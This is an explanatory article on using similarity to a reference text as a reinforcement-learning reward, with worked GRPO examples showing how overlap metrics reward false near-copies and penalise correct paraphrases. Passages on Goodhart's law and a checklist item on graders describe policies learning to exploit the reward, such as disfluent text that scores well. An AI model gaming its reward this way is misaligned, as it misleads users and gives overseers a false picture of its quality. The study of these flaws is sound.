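# What Rewards for Similarity to a Reference Text Teach Language Models

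## How closeness to a reference becomes a reward

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then adjust it for particular tasks, such as answering questions or translating. One way to adjust it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a program gives each one a score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The model being trained is called the policy.

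Reinforcement learning needs a number that scores each output, and that number can be hard to get. When the task is to write software, developers can get it by running the software against tests. They can't check a translation or an explanation this way, so they often use a reference, which is a text by a person or another model that they take to be a good response to the same prompt. The reward then measures how closely the policy's output resembles the reference. Developers can measure resemblance by counting shared words, comparing the two texts' vectors in a neural network, or having a second language model read and judge both texts. These measures all correlate to some degree with correctness and good writing, but none measures either directly.

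### One training step

Much recent work on such rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. In a single step, the prompt might be "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and the reference "Mary Shelley". The policy answers four times, and the answers differ because it samples its words. Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 if not. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

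| Sampled answer | Token F1 | Advantage | Exact match | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 1.00 | +1.13 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 0.80 | +0.60 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Percy Shelley | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Bram Stoker | 0.00 | −1.53 | 0 | −0.58 |

The advantage says how an output did relative to the rest of its group. For output *i* with reward $r_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

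Under token F1, the four rewards have a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of 0.377, so "Mary Shelley" gets an advantage of (1 − 0.575)/0.377, or 1.13. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The second answer is correct, but only token F1 makes it more likely. Exact match gives it the same negative advantage as "Bram Stoker".

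To turn advantages into changed probabilities, GRPO maximizes the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated policy gives to output *i*, divided by the probability it had when the policy sampled it. Raising $\rho_i$ improves the objective when the advantage is positive, and lowering it does so when the advantage is negative. The clip removes any gain from moving the ratio further than ε, often 0.2, from 1 in the direction the advantage favors. The last term is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$, a frozen copy of the starting model. Its weight β varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, whereas in the translation experiments of *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) set it to zero after observing that the penalty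 limited how much the policy explored different response lengths.

When an output gets a single score, every token in it gets the same advantage. The update therefore doesn't treat "Wollstonecraft" differently from the other words, even though it is the word that kept the second answer from being an exact match. A search agent writes queries to a search engine before it answers, so its output also includes its reasoning and queries, and a score computed on a two-word answer changes the probability of all of them.

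The group comparison also means that the model learns nothing from a prompt when every output in the group earns the same score, because every advantage is then zero, however many of the outputs were wrong. This effect is central to the argument of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026). Exact match produces many such groups on hard questions. A reward with partial credit produces fewer, which is much of its appeal.

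With partial credit, however, a wrong answer can earn as large an advantage as a right one, because dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the difference in scores. Suppose the policy answers "Percy Shelley" once and three times gives names that share no word with the reference. The scores are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, and "Percy Shelley" gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the right answer got under exact match in the table. It would still get +1.73 if its score were 0.05. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division favors prompts whose outputs vary little in correctness. It adds that without the division, prompts with many failures and a few successes count for less, though they may carry the most useful signal.

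### The formulas

The simplest measures are overlap rewards, which count words or word sequences that the output and the reference have in common. *PiCA* (2026), a paper on search agents, gives the usual definitions of the two for short answers. With an output $\hat{y}$ and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable references,

$$\text{EM} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \text{ for some } y \in \mathcal{Y}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{F1} = \max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \frac{2\,|T_{\hat{y}} \cap T_y|}{|T_{\hat{y}}| + |T_y|},$$

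where $T$ stands for the tokens of a text. The F1 expression equals the harmonic mean of precision (the share of output words found in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words found in the output). Before comparing, the scoring program normally puts both texts in lower case and strips punctuation and articles, so "the Beatles" matches "Beatles".

BLEU dates from 2002 and comes from machine translation. It looks at sequences of one, two, three and four words, called n-grams, and computes for each length the fraction $p_n$ of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A repeated n-gram counts at most as often as the reference contains it. As Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, write it,

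$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP}\cdot\exp\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\Big), \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c > r\\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r\end{cases}$$

with *c* the length of the output and *r* that of the reference. The weights $w_n$ are normally ¼ each, which makes the exponential a geometric mean of the four fractions. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it a policy could write three safe words and collect perfect precision. Padding needs no separate penalty, since unmatched words already lower the fractions. One awkward property is that a single $p_n$ of zero makes the whole score zero, and for that reason Chang and colleagues add smoothing. With several references, an n-gram can find its match in any of them.

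ROUGE-L, from a family of measures for summaries, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS): the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For an output of *c* words and a reference of *r* words,

$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{r}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

An example shows how BLEU, ROUGE-L and token F1 can differ. The reference is "The bridge opened to traffic on 19 March 1932" and the output is "The bridge opened to traffic in March 1932". Seven of the output's eight words occur in the reference, as do 5 of its 7 two-word sequences, 3 of 6 three-word sequences and 2 of 5 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.59 and the brevity penalty for eight words against nine is 0.88, so BLEU is 0.52. The longest common subsequence has seven words, so ROUGE-L is 14/17, or 0.82. Token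 F1 is also 0.82 if the articles are kept. Reordering the output to "In March 1932 the bridge opened to traffic" preserves its meaning and leaves token F1 unchanged. BLEU also stays at 0.52, ignoring capitals, because the reordering happens to break no matching sequence. ROUGE-L falls to 0.59 because the longest common subsequence is now only "the bridge opened to traffic".

Embedding rewards compare vectors. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

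$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. BERTScore applies the same operation token by token. It gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding sentence, then pairs every token with its most similar counterpart in the other text. For reference tokens $x_i$ and output tokens $y_j$,

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(x_i, y_j), \qquad \text{BERTScore} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

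"Automobile" can therefore earn most of the credit for "car", where an overlap reward would give none.

A learned metric replaces the fixed formula with a model trained to predict human ratings of a text. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called PrefBERT, which takes the reference and the output together and returns a number between 0 and 1. It was trained on about 19,000 examples with quality ratings from 1 to 5. Some learned metrics, such as the translation metric COMETKiwi, use no reference and take only the source sentence and its translation.

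A judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions in its prompt. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Graders* includes a sample prompt that gives the judge the reference and instructs it to return 1 if the model's answer matches the reference exactly, 0.5 if the two are "somewhat similar in meaning", and 0 otherwise.

### Comparing systems and training one

Researchers built most of these measures to compare finished systems. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since both score the quality of generated text, and that researchers in the two fields have repeated each other's mistakes because they don't read each other's work. Yet a metric good enough for a leaderboard may still be a poor reward. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure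 once it becomes a target. The arithmetic of GRPO shows how this happens.

Write the reward as real quality plus an error, *r* = *q* + *e*. Someone comparing two translation systems averages *r* over perhaps a thousand sentences. Errors that raise both averages equally leave the ranking alone, and errors that fall at random mostly cancel. In training, the comparison is between several outputs that the same policy wrote for the same prompt, and these are often about equally good. Where they are, *q* drops out of the advantage and what remains is

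$$A_i = \frac{e_i - \text{mean}(e)}{\text{std}(e)}.$$

If two translations are equally correct, any difference between their BLEU scores is error, and that error alone determines which one training favors. Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the difference. In a group of two, scores of 0.52 and 0.50 therefore become advantages of +1 and −1, the same as for a perfect translation and gibberish.

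The policy then writes its next outputs with the new probabilities, and any scoring error that consistently favors a habit favors it again. Training also produces kinds of text that the metric never had to score in evaluations. BLEU ranks translation systems reasonably well when all of them write grammatical sentences, but it doesn't measure grammar directly, so a policy can learn to earn reward with a jumble of relevant words. According to Gehrmann, this happened with early overlap rewards, under which models wrote disfluent text that scored well. Researchers responded by mixing in ordinary word-by-word training or adding hand-made rewards, and later by switching to semantic metrics, which reduced the problem. *DeepSeekMath* attributes the weakness to the algorithms themselves, which "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and notes that even a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning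 steps contains about 20% wrong labels.

Not every flaw in the reward is dangerous. An error unrelated to anything in the policy's writing is noise, which slows learning but teaches no habit. A consistent error matters only if the policy sometimes produces text that the error rewards, and a capable starting model may rarely write jumbles of words. Chang and colleagues credit stronger base models, better references and better algorithms for their success with BLEU where earlier attempts struggled. The drift penalty also helps in the experiments that keep it.

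The flaw does not show up in the reward itself. *Learning to Program Retrievals* (2026), a paper on search agents, uses exact match on open-domain questions as both the training reward and the test. This makes results easy to compare with earlier work, but a better test score is then weak evidence about correct answers that exact match rejects. OpenAI advises developers to check the grader against human experts, because a model that has learned to exploit the grader will score well with the grader but badly with the experts.

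### The same reference in supervised fine-tuning

References had a use in training long before anyone turned them into rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy learns to reproduce the reference word by word. *DeepSeekMath* expresses both methods in one formula, in which the update for an output *o* to a prompt *q* is an average over tokens of

$$G \cdot \nabla \log \pi(o_t \mid q,\, o_{<t}),$$

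the direction that makes token $o_t$ more likely after the tokens before it, multiplied by a coefficient *G*. Supervised fine-tuning takes *o* from the reference and sets *G* to 1 for every token. GRPO takes *o* from the policy's own samples, and *G* is essentially the advantage, which can be negative.

In the *Frankenstein* example, supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of "Mary Shelley", and the other three answers lose probability only as a side effect. It doesn't evaluate those answers, so it draws no distinction between the author's full name and Bram Stoker. A similarity reward scores and ranks them. The difference is greater for long answers. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the reference, including its accidental turns of phrase, whereas a similarity reward lets the policy write anything that scores well. Whether this freedom helps depends on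 the score.

The methods also prepare a model for different situations. During supervised fine-tuning, the model always continues from the reference's words, but in use it must continue from its own, including any mistakes, and its users judge it by a different measure from the one it was trained on. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and Gehrmann recounts that it was a main reason researchers began to optimize metrics directly.

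Supervised fine-tuning still has one clear advantage over reinforcement learning. It can teach a text the policy would never have produced, while reinforcement learning can only choose among the policy's samples. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns developers that a model with a 0% success rate at a task will not improve through reinforcement fine-tuning. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* found that training with a learned reward model made the policy's majority answer over several attempts more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. The training had moved probability toward answers the model could already give.

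Chang and colleagues concede that no strictly fair setup exists for comparing GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. They trained on 5,000 prompts with eight samples each, and at their batch size one pass gives GRPO 1,250 updates and supervised fine-tuning about 156. They therefore also ran a longer supervised version, which did considerably better on two of their three base models.

### Cost, and current use

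The usual alternative for open-ended text is a reward model, which learns from large numbers of human preferences between pairs of outputs and has to run on every sample. A similarity reward doesn't need the preferences, and if it measures overlap, it doesn't need a neural network either. Chang and colleagues report that the fastest BLEU program they timed took 0.0008 seconds per output, 48 times faster than a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which took 0.0393 seconds. The BLEU program they used in training took 0.0048 seconds, about eight times faster than the reward model.

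BLEU's speed saves only a little time. Chang and colleagues' main runs each scored 40,000 outputs, which at the single-example timings would take about 26 minutes with the reward model and three with BLEU. The larger saving is not having to build the reward model or keep it in memory. References also cost money, but they can be cheap when another model writes them. Chang and colleagues paid about $350 for four commercial models' responses to 50,000 prompts.

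Overlap rewards are most firmly established in search agents, because the answers are short and question-answering datasets come with references. Jayadas and colleagues build on systems such as Search-R1, which rewards only exact match, and ReSearch, which rewards token F1 and gives a small minimum reward for output in the right format. *SIGHT* (2026) uses token F1 plus a bonus of 0.1 when the agent has searched and its answer shares at least one word with the reference. For questions whose answer is a set of numbers, *Learning to Program Retrievals* computes F1 over the set instead of over tokens, so order and formatting don't affect the score.

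Feng and colleagues trained translation policies on BLEU, on COMETKiwi, and on the sum of the two. An output in the wrong format got −3, and one in the right format got 1 plus its quality score. Chang and colleagues used BLEU as a reward for general instruction following, which most researchers had thought too open-ended for it. Li and colleagues used ROUGE-L, BERTScore and PrefBERT as rewards for paragraph-length answers.

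Commercial services have offered these rewards ready-made. OpenAI's graders include BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR (which also credits synonyms) and approximate string matching, all with scores between 0 and 1. They also include cosine similarity, but only for evaluation. OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The timetable also scheduled o4-mini, the only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning, to shut down on October 23, 2026.

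Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents a similar service with the same overlap measures, for o4-mini and, in a private preview, GPT-5. One of its sample configurations takes the average of a BLEU score against a reference summary and a check on a label. Microsoft was still extending the service in April 2026, when it added three GPT-4.1 models as judges (Microsoft, 2026).

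## Negation and number errors under word-overlap rewards

An overlap reward gives equal credit for every word an output shares with the reference, so "not" counts as much as "the". An output that reverses a claim or gets the one important figure wrong may lose credit for only one word, while an accurate paraphrase can lose most of the reward.

Suppose the reference is "The trial did not show a benefit for patients over 65" and the policy samples these four outputs:

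| Output | Faithful? | Token F1 and ROUGE-L | Advantage | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trial did show a benefit for patients over 65. | No | 0.95 | +0.95 | 0.71 |
| The trial did not show a benefit for patients over 45. | No | 0.91 | +0.81 | 0.89 |
| The trial showed no benefit in patients over 65. | Yes | 0.60 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Researchers found no advantage in patients older than 65. | Yes | 0.20 | −1.55 | 0 |

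The reference has eleven words. The output without "not" has ten, all in the reference, so its token F1 is 2 × 10/(10 + 11), or 0.95. The output with the wrong age shares ten of its eleven words with the reference and gets 20/22, or 0.91. "The trial showed no benefit in patients over 65" shares six of its nine words and gets 0.60. The last output shares only "patients" and "65" and gets 0.20. ROUGE-L gives the same four scores because the shared words appear in the same order as in the reference. Leaving out the articles, as many scoring programs do, changes each score by at most about 0.02.

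The advantages in the table are computed from the token F1 scores, which have a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Both false sentences score above the mean and both faithful ones score below it, so a GRPO step makes the false ones more likely and the faithful ones less likely. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage, so training on the sentence without "not" raises the probability of "show" right after "The trial did". Training on the sentence with the wrong age raises the probability of "not" there instead, but its advantage is smaller, and it also raises the probability of "45".

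BLEU gives both faithful sentences zero because neither shares a four-word sequence with the reference. It gives the wrong age 0.89 and the missing "not" 0.71. The wrong age scores higher because "65" is the last word, so replacing it changes only four sequences, one of each length from one to four words. Removing "not" from the middle creates six sequences that the reference lacks, and it also makes the output short enough to trigger BLEU's brevity penalty. The BLEU program that Chang and colleagues used counts the full stop as a word. Before smoothing, its scores are 0.83 for the wrong age, 0.74 for the missing "not", and 0.27 and 0 for the faithful sentences.

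### The cost of one wrong word

The same arithmetic gives the cost in token F1 of a single error in a text of any length. Take a reference of *n* words and an output identical to it except for one error. If the error replaces a word with one that the reference doesn't contain, the texts share *n* − 1 words and the output loses

$$1 - \frac{2(n-1)}{2n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

If the error drops a word, the output is also one word shorter and loses

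$$1 - \frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1} = \frac{1}{2n-1}.$$

Replacing a word lowers both precision and recall, while dropping one lowers only recall and so reduces the score about half as much. The reward therefore penalizes a harmless synonym more than a missing "not". "The study did not show a benefit for patients over 65", which replaces one word of the reference with a synonym, scores 0.91. Dropping "not" from the reference reverses the finding but scores 0.95.

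Inserting a word lowers token F1 by 1/(2*n* + 1), slightly less again. *Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) pointed out that a few added negations can reverse the meaning of a reference summary while BLEU and ROUGE stay high. Token F1 also stays high, since inserting "not" three times into a 100-word reference summary leaves the score at 200/203, or 0.985.

ROUGE-L follows the same formulas as long as the other words keep their order. BLEU falls further. A word in the middle of a text belongs to one one-word sequence, two two-word sequences, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences, ten in all. Replacing it breaks all ten, and since BLEU takes a geometric mean of four fractions, the loss is roughly 10/(4*n*), or 2.5/*n*. Dropping the word breaks fewer sequences, but the brevity penalty brings the total loss to about the same amount.

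| Words in reference | Token F1 lost by dropping "not" | Token F1 lost by one wrong number | BLEU lost by either error mid-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.048 | 0.091 | about 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.052 |
| 300 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.008 |

Dropping a "not" lowers token F1 less in a longer text, although the reversed claim misleads the reader just as badly. In a 300-word summary, replacing ten words with harmless synonyms lowers token F1 by 0.033, about twenty times as much as dropping the "not".

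*Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) describes a related experiment in which one set of human image captions was treated as a system's output, corrupted, and scored against four other sets. Dropping the word "a" throughout lowered BLEU by 53.8%, whereas substituting another word for "people" lowered BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE by less than 0.4 points. Much of this difference reflects how often "a" occurs in captions. But the total penalty for an error under an overlap reward does depend on how many words the error affects, even though a caption without articles is still far more informative than one in which "people" has been replaced.

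### Wrong dates and names in short answers

A wrong word lowers a word-overlap score most when the answer is short, but even then the score can stay high. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, a study of search agents, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared token F1 with the verdicts of a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,176 question-answer pairs. They checked 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found strong agreement with their own.

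Some of the wrong answers that token F1 rewarded were dates and names:

| Reference | Wrong answer | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 1943 | June 3, 1943 | 0.67 |
| June 16, 1911 | June 16, 1909 | 0.67 |
| Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 |

Each answer has three words, one of them wrong, so each scores 0.67. In training, that is often enough to get a positive advantage. In a group of eight outputs where one gives the wrong date and any other wrong answers share no words with the reference, the wrong date gets a positive advantage if four or fewer outputs are right.

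Token F1 did even worse on mathematical answers. The reference for one question was 2ℤ, the even integers, and the agent answered ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2. The answer scored 1.00 because the two expressions use the same symbols, and Wan and colleagues' version of token F1 compares sets of tokens and ignores their order. Another answer began a polynomial with 1 + *x* + *x*² + *x*³ instead of 1 + 3*x* + 6*x*² + 8*x*³ and scored 0.82, although three of those four coefficients were wrong. An incorrect fraction scored 0.86.

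The audit gives examples of these false positives without counting them, and also lists correct answers that scored zero. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), which examines how researchers evaluate methods for detecting false statements by language models, found that both kinds of error are frequent when researchers use ROUGE to judge whether answers are correct. The most common error in that study was a low score for a correct but wordy answer, not a high score for a false one.

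### When only the error differs

The sentence without "not" did well in the opening example because it was compared with paraphrases. If the policy instead samples only the exact reference and the same sentence without "not", their rewards of 1.00 and 0.95 become advantages of +1 and −1. Training then discourages the false sentence as strongly as if its reward had been 0.

The same holds for larger groups. Let a share *p* of the outputs be correct, and let the others score lower by a gap *d*. The standard deviation is then $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so *d* cancels and the advantages are

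$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

If one output in eight drops the "not", it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. These advantages are the same for an 11-word sentence and a 300-word summary, even though dropping the word lowers the summary's reward by only 0.002. Wan and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which makes every advantage in a group of eight about 6% smaller.

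RLOO, an alternative to GRPO, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Under RLOO, the faulty 300-word summary would get an advantage of about −0.0015, which would have little effect on training compared with prompts that have larger differences in reward. Wan and colleagues consider the extra weight GRPO gives to narrow ranges of reward one of its biases, but it is useful here because the factual error alone accounts for the difference in reward.

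Groups like this are plausible when answers are one sentence long. They are very unlikely for long answers, since a policy rarely produces the same 300 words twice. Once the wording varies, those differences largely determine the advantages. In the opening example, dropping the "not" lowers token F1 by 0.048. The standard deviation is 0.30, so the advantage falls by only about 0.16. An output that copies the reference except for the "not" gets a positive advantage in any group whose mean token F1 is below 0.95.

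Adding the exact reference to the four original outputs gives a mixture of the two cases. The reference gets an advantage of +0.89, the sentence without "not" still gets +0.73, and the sentence with the wrong age gets +0.59, so both false sentences still become more likely relative to the faithful paraphrases. But the reference and the wrong-age sentence both continue "The trial did" with "not", and their combined advantage of 1.48 exceeds the 0.73 for "show". If the two words were equally likely before the step, the correct word, "not", becomes more likely than "show", though the policy still learns to avoid paraphrase.

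Training on token F1 therefore doesn't always teach a policy to drop negations. If the policy drops "not" equally often whatever its other wording, and otherwise uses the same "not" as the reference, then outputs that keep the word score slightly higher on average, and training over many prompts slowly favors keeping it. The risk of learning to drop negations is greatest when the false outputs also tend to have the wording closest to the reference.

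A word-overlap reward can score a false sentence above an otherwise identical true one if the policy expresses negation differently from the reference. "The trial showed no benefit in patients over 65" scores 0.60. Replacing "no" with "a" makes the sentence false and raises its score to 0.70, because the reference contains "a" but not "no". If the program ignores articles, the score still rises, from 0.59 to 0.63. In a group of these two sentences, the false one gets a normalized reward of +1.

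### Tests on altered translations

Researchers have tested BLEU and ROUGE on this kind of error mainly in machine translation. For *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) took machine translations into English from ten languages, introduced a single mistake into each, and checked whether a metric scored the original above the altered version. A tie counted as a failure. The table shows how often BLEU and ROUGE-2 (which counts shared two-word sequences) passed.

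| Mistake introduced | BLEU | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Name replaced | 90.5% | 87.7% |
| Number replaced | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Word replaced by its antonym | 65.4% | 57.7% |

So overlap measures usually rank the correct text higher when nothing else differs. Antonyms are the exception, probably because of ties. If the translation says "pain" where the reference says "ache", changing "pain" to "pleasure" breaks no match, because "pain" didn't match either. Translators usually write numbers and names the same way, so changing one normally breaks a match. The negation result may somewhat overstate how well these measures detect negation errors, because most of the edits turned a positive sentence into a negative one. Changing "recommended" to "didn't recommend", for example, alters more of the text than deleting a "not".

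A metric can also pass this test with only a tiny difference in score. BLEU passed slightly more often when the mistake was a harmless repetition of the last word (93.2%) than when it was a reversed claim. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, therefore measured the size of the drop. They altered texts with 34 templates across six tasks and asked people how much they would lower their own scores for each altered text. One template changes names, so "Cameron is the director of Titanic" becomes "Kate is the director of Titanic". The altered sentence would still get a token F1 of 0.83 against the original. For several templates, the drops in the automatic scores did not match the drops in the human scores.

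A harder test compares a false near-copy of the reference with a correct translation that is worded differently, which is closer to what happens in a GRPO group with varied samples. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) built such a test for wrong numbers and names in *ACES*, with three levels of difficulty. In their example, the reference is "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album", and the false translation replaces "Madonna" with "Garza".

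At the easiest level, the correct translation begins with "However" and otherwise follows the reference, and the false translation is the same sentence with the wrong name. At the middle level, the correct translation stays the same, but the false one is now the reference itself with the wrong name. The hardest level keeps that false translation and changes the correct one to "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the scores are:

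| Level | Token F1, correct / false | ROUGE-L, correct / false | BLEU, correct / false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.72 / 0.50 |
| Middle | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.91 | 0.72 / 0.70 |
| Hardest | 0.55 / 0.91 | 0.18 / 0.91 | 0 / 0.70 |

At the middle level, ROUGE-L gives the same score for moving "however" as for naming the wrong singer. At the hardest level, all three measures score the false translation far higher than the correct one. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) warns developers about the same pattern in question answering. In its example, a false answer about Apollo 11 repeats most of the reference's phrases and would get a higher ROUGE score than a correct answer that uses synonyms such as "main goal".

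Amrhein and colleagues collected other cases in which the false translation has the advantage or at least draws level:

- The reference places a speaker in Toronto in 1924, Oslo in 1932 and Zurich in 1936. The false translation swaps Oslo and Zurich but uses exactly the same words as the reference, so its token F1 is 1.00. The correct translation, in a different style, gets 0.62.
- The reference says "November". One translation correctly abbreviates it to "Nov." and another says "August". Neither word matches, so any measure that counts whole words gives the two translations the same score.
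- The reference describes a section "100 feet wide". A translation that correctly converts this to 30.5 metres gets a token F1 of 0.43, while one that says 100 metres gets 0.52 because it keeps the matching number.

In *ACES* (2023), a later round of the test, BLEU scored −0.227 on the mistranslation category. On this scale, 1 means that a metric always ranks the better translation higher and −1 that it always ranks the worse one higher. BLEU did much better on translations with added material (0.742) and much worse on translations that contradict real-world knowledge (−0.768). The mistranslation category has 24,457 examples and covers ambiguous words, pronouns and idioms as well as numbers and names, so −0.227 doesn't measure number errors alone. The designers also built many of the false translations by editing the reference, which gives those translations an advantage under any overlap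 measure. The test shows how BLEU ranks a false near-copy of the reference against a correct paraphrase, but a policy in training may produce that pairing much less often.

How often the reward reinforces negation errors depends partly on how often the policy makes them. In *It's not a Non-Issue*, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) examined translations into English by systems from the 2018 and 2019 rounds of an annual competition. Among sentences whose reference contained a negation, the share with a serious negation error ranged from 2.7% for translations from Finnish to 17.2% for those from Turkish. Those systems are old, and a stronger policy should make fewer of these errors.

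Their examples include errors other than a missing "not". The reference for one Finnish sentence is "The reason is not the Last Judgment", and the best system wrote "The last judgment is not the reason". The two sentences contain the same words in a different order, so token F1 is 1.00 but ROUGE-L is 0.57.

Hossain and colleagues also compared BLEU's ranking of the competing systems with the ranking by human raters. For Chinese-to-English translation in 2018, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 on sentences without negation and 0.47 on sentences with it. In every translation direction that didn't involve Finnish or Turkish, the correlation was either lower or only slightly higher on sentences with negation. Each comparison covers a modest number of systems, so the individual figures are rough.

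In ordinary chatbot answers, an overlap reward can also favor the correct number. Chang and colleagues show two answers to a request for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and English. The answer that gave the reference's figure of 6.1 billion got a BLEU score of 0.18, and the one that gave 6.955 billion got 0.10. The better answer also matched the reference's headings for the two languages, so the correct number accounts for only part of the difference.

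## Correct answers in other words: the paraphrase penalty

Overlap rewards also make the opposite mistake: they give little or nothing to a correct answer whose wording differs from the reference's. This is a false negative. Wan and colleagues list examples in their audit of token F1. All of these correct answers scored zero:

| Question | Reference | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population of an island in 2020 | 56000 | 56,000 |
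| Length of a river | 1472 km | 1,472 kilometres |
| Which stanza | 2 | Second |
| Best Actor at the 2015 BAFTA awards | eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne |
| Why there were no Soviet medals in 1984 | their nations boycotted games | Boycott |

Text processing causes some of these failures. Wan and colleagues describe a scoring program that deletes punctuation, so "56,000" should have become "56000" and scored 1. It scored 0, which suggests that the program split the number at the comma instead. But even a program that reduced words to their stems would give "boycott" a token F1 of only 0.40, because the reference has three more words.

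A false negative affects the other outputs in its group too. Suppose the policy answers the river question eight times, and exact match rewards only the outputs that copy the reference:

| Output | Times sampled | Advantage under exact match | Advantage if every correct answer counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1472 km | 2 | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 1,472 kilometres | 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| A wrong length | 2 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

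Four of the six outputs that this step makes less likely are correct. The wrong lengths get only a third of the penalty they would get if every correct answer were rewarded. The average advantage of the six correct outputs is +0.19, so the step does favor right answers over wrong ones, but it favors the abbreviation "km" much more strongly. If the policy had never written "1472 km", all eight rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the step.

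### How often checkers reject correct answers

The best measurements come from mathematics, where developers commonly use rule-based checkers. These programs extract the final answer, convert it to a standard form, and apply hand-written rules to decide whether it equals the reference. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The researchers compared the checkers' verdicts with GPT-4o's, and two people who reviewed 1,000 of GPT-4o's verdicts largely agreed with them. The table shows the share of correct answers that each checker rejected on four sets of mathematics questions and one set of general science questions.

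| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

The Verl checker mostly compares strings, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. In mathematics, Verl rejects an average of 14% of correct answers, the figure Huang and colleagues put first, and the other two reject 7% to 8%. At least 98% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference had π/4. Another gave *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 where the reference used the symbol for choosing four things from *n*.

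The rejection rate rises as models get stronger. Huang and colleagues explain that strong models solve complex questions that weaker ones can't, and that the rules fail most often on those questions. Suppose a checker rejects 2% of correct answers to easy questions and 30% of correct answers to hard ones. It would reject 31 of 850 correct answers (3.6%) from a weak model that solves 800 easy questions and 50 hard ones, but 199 of 1,550 (12.8%) from a strong model that solves 950 easy questions and 600 hard ones. Stronger models may also vary their formatting more, which is how Xin (2026) interprets the result in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*

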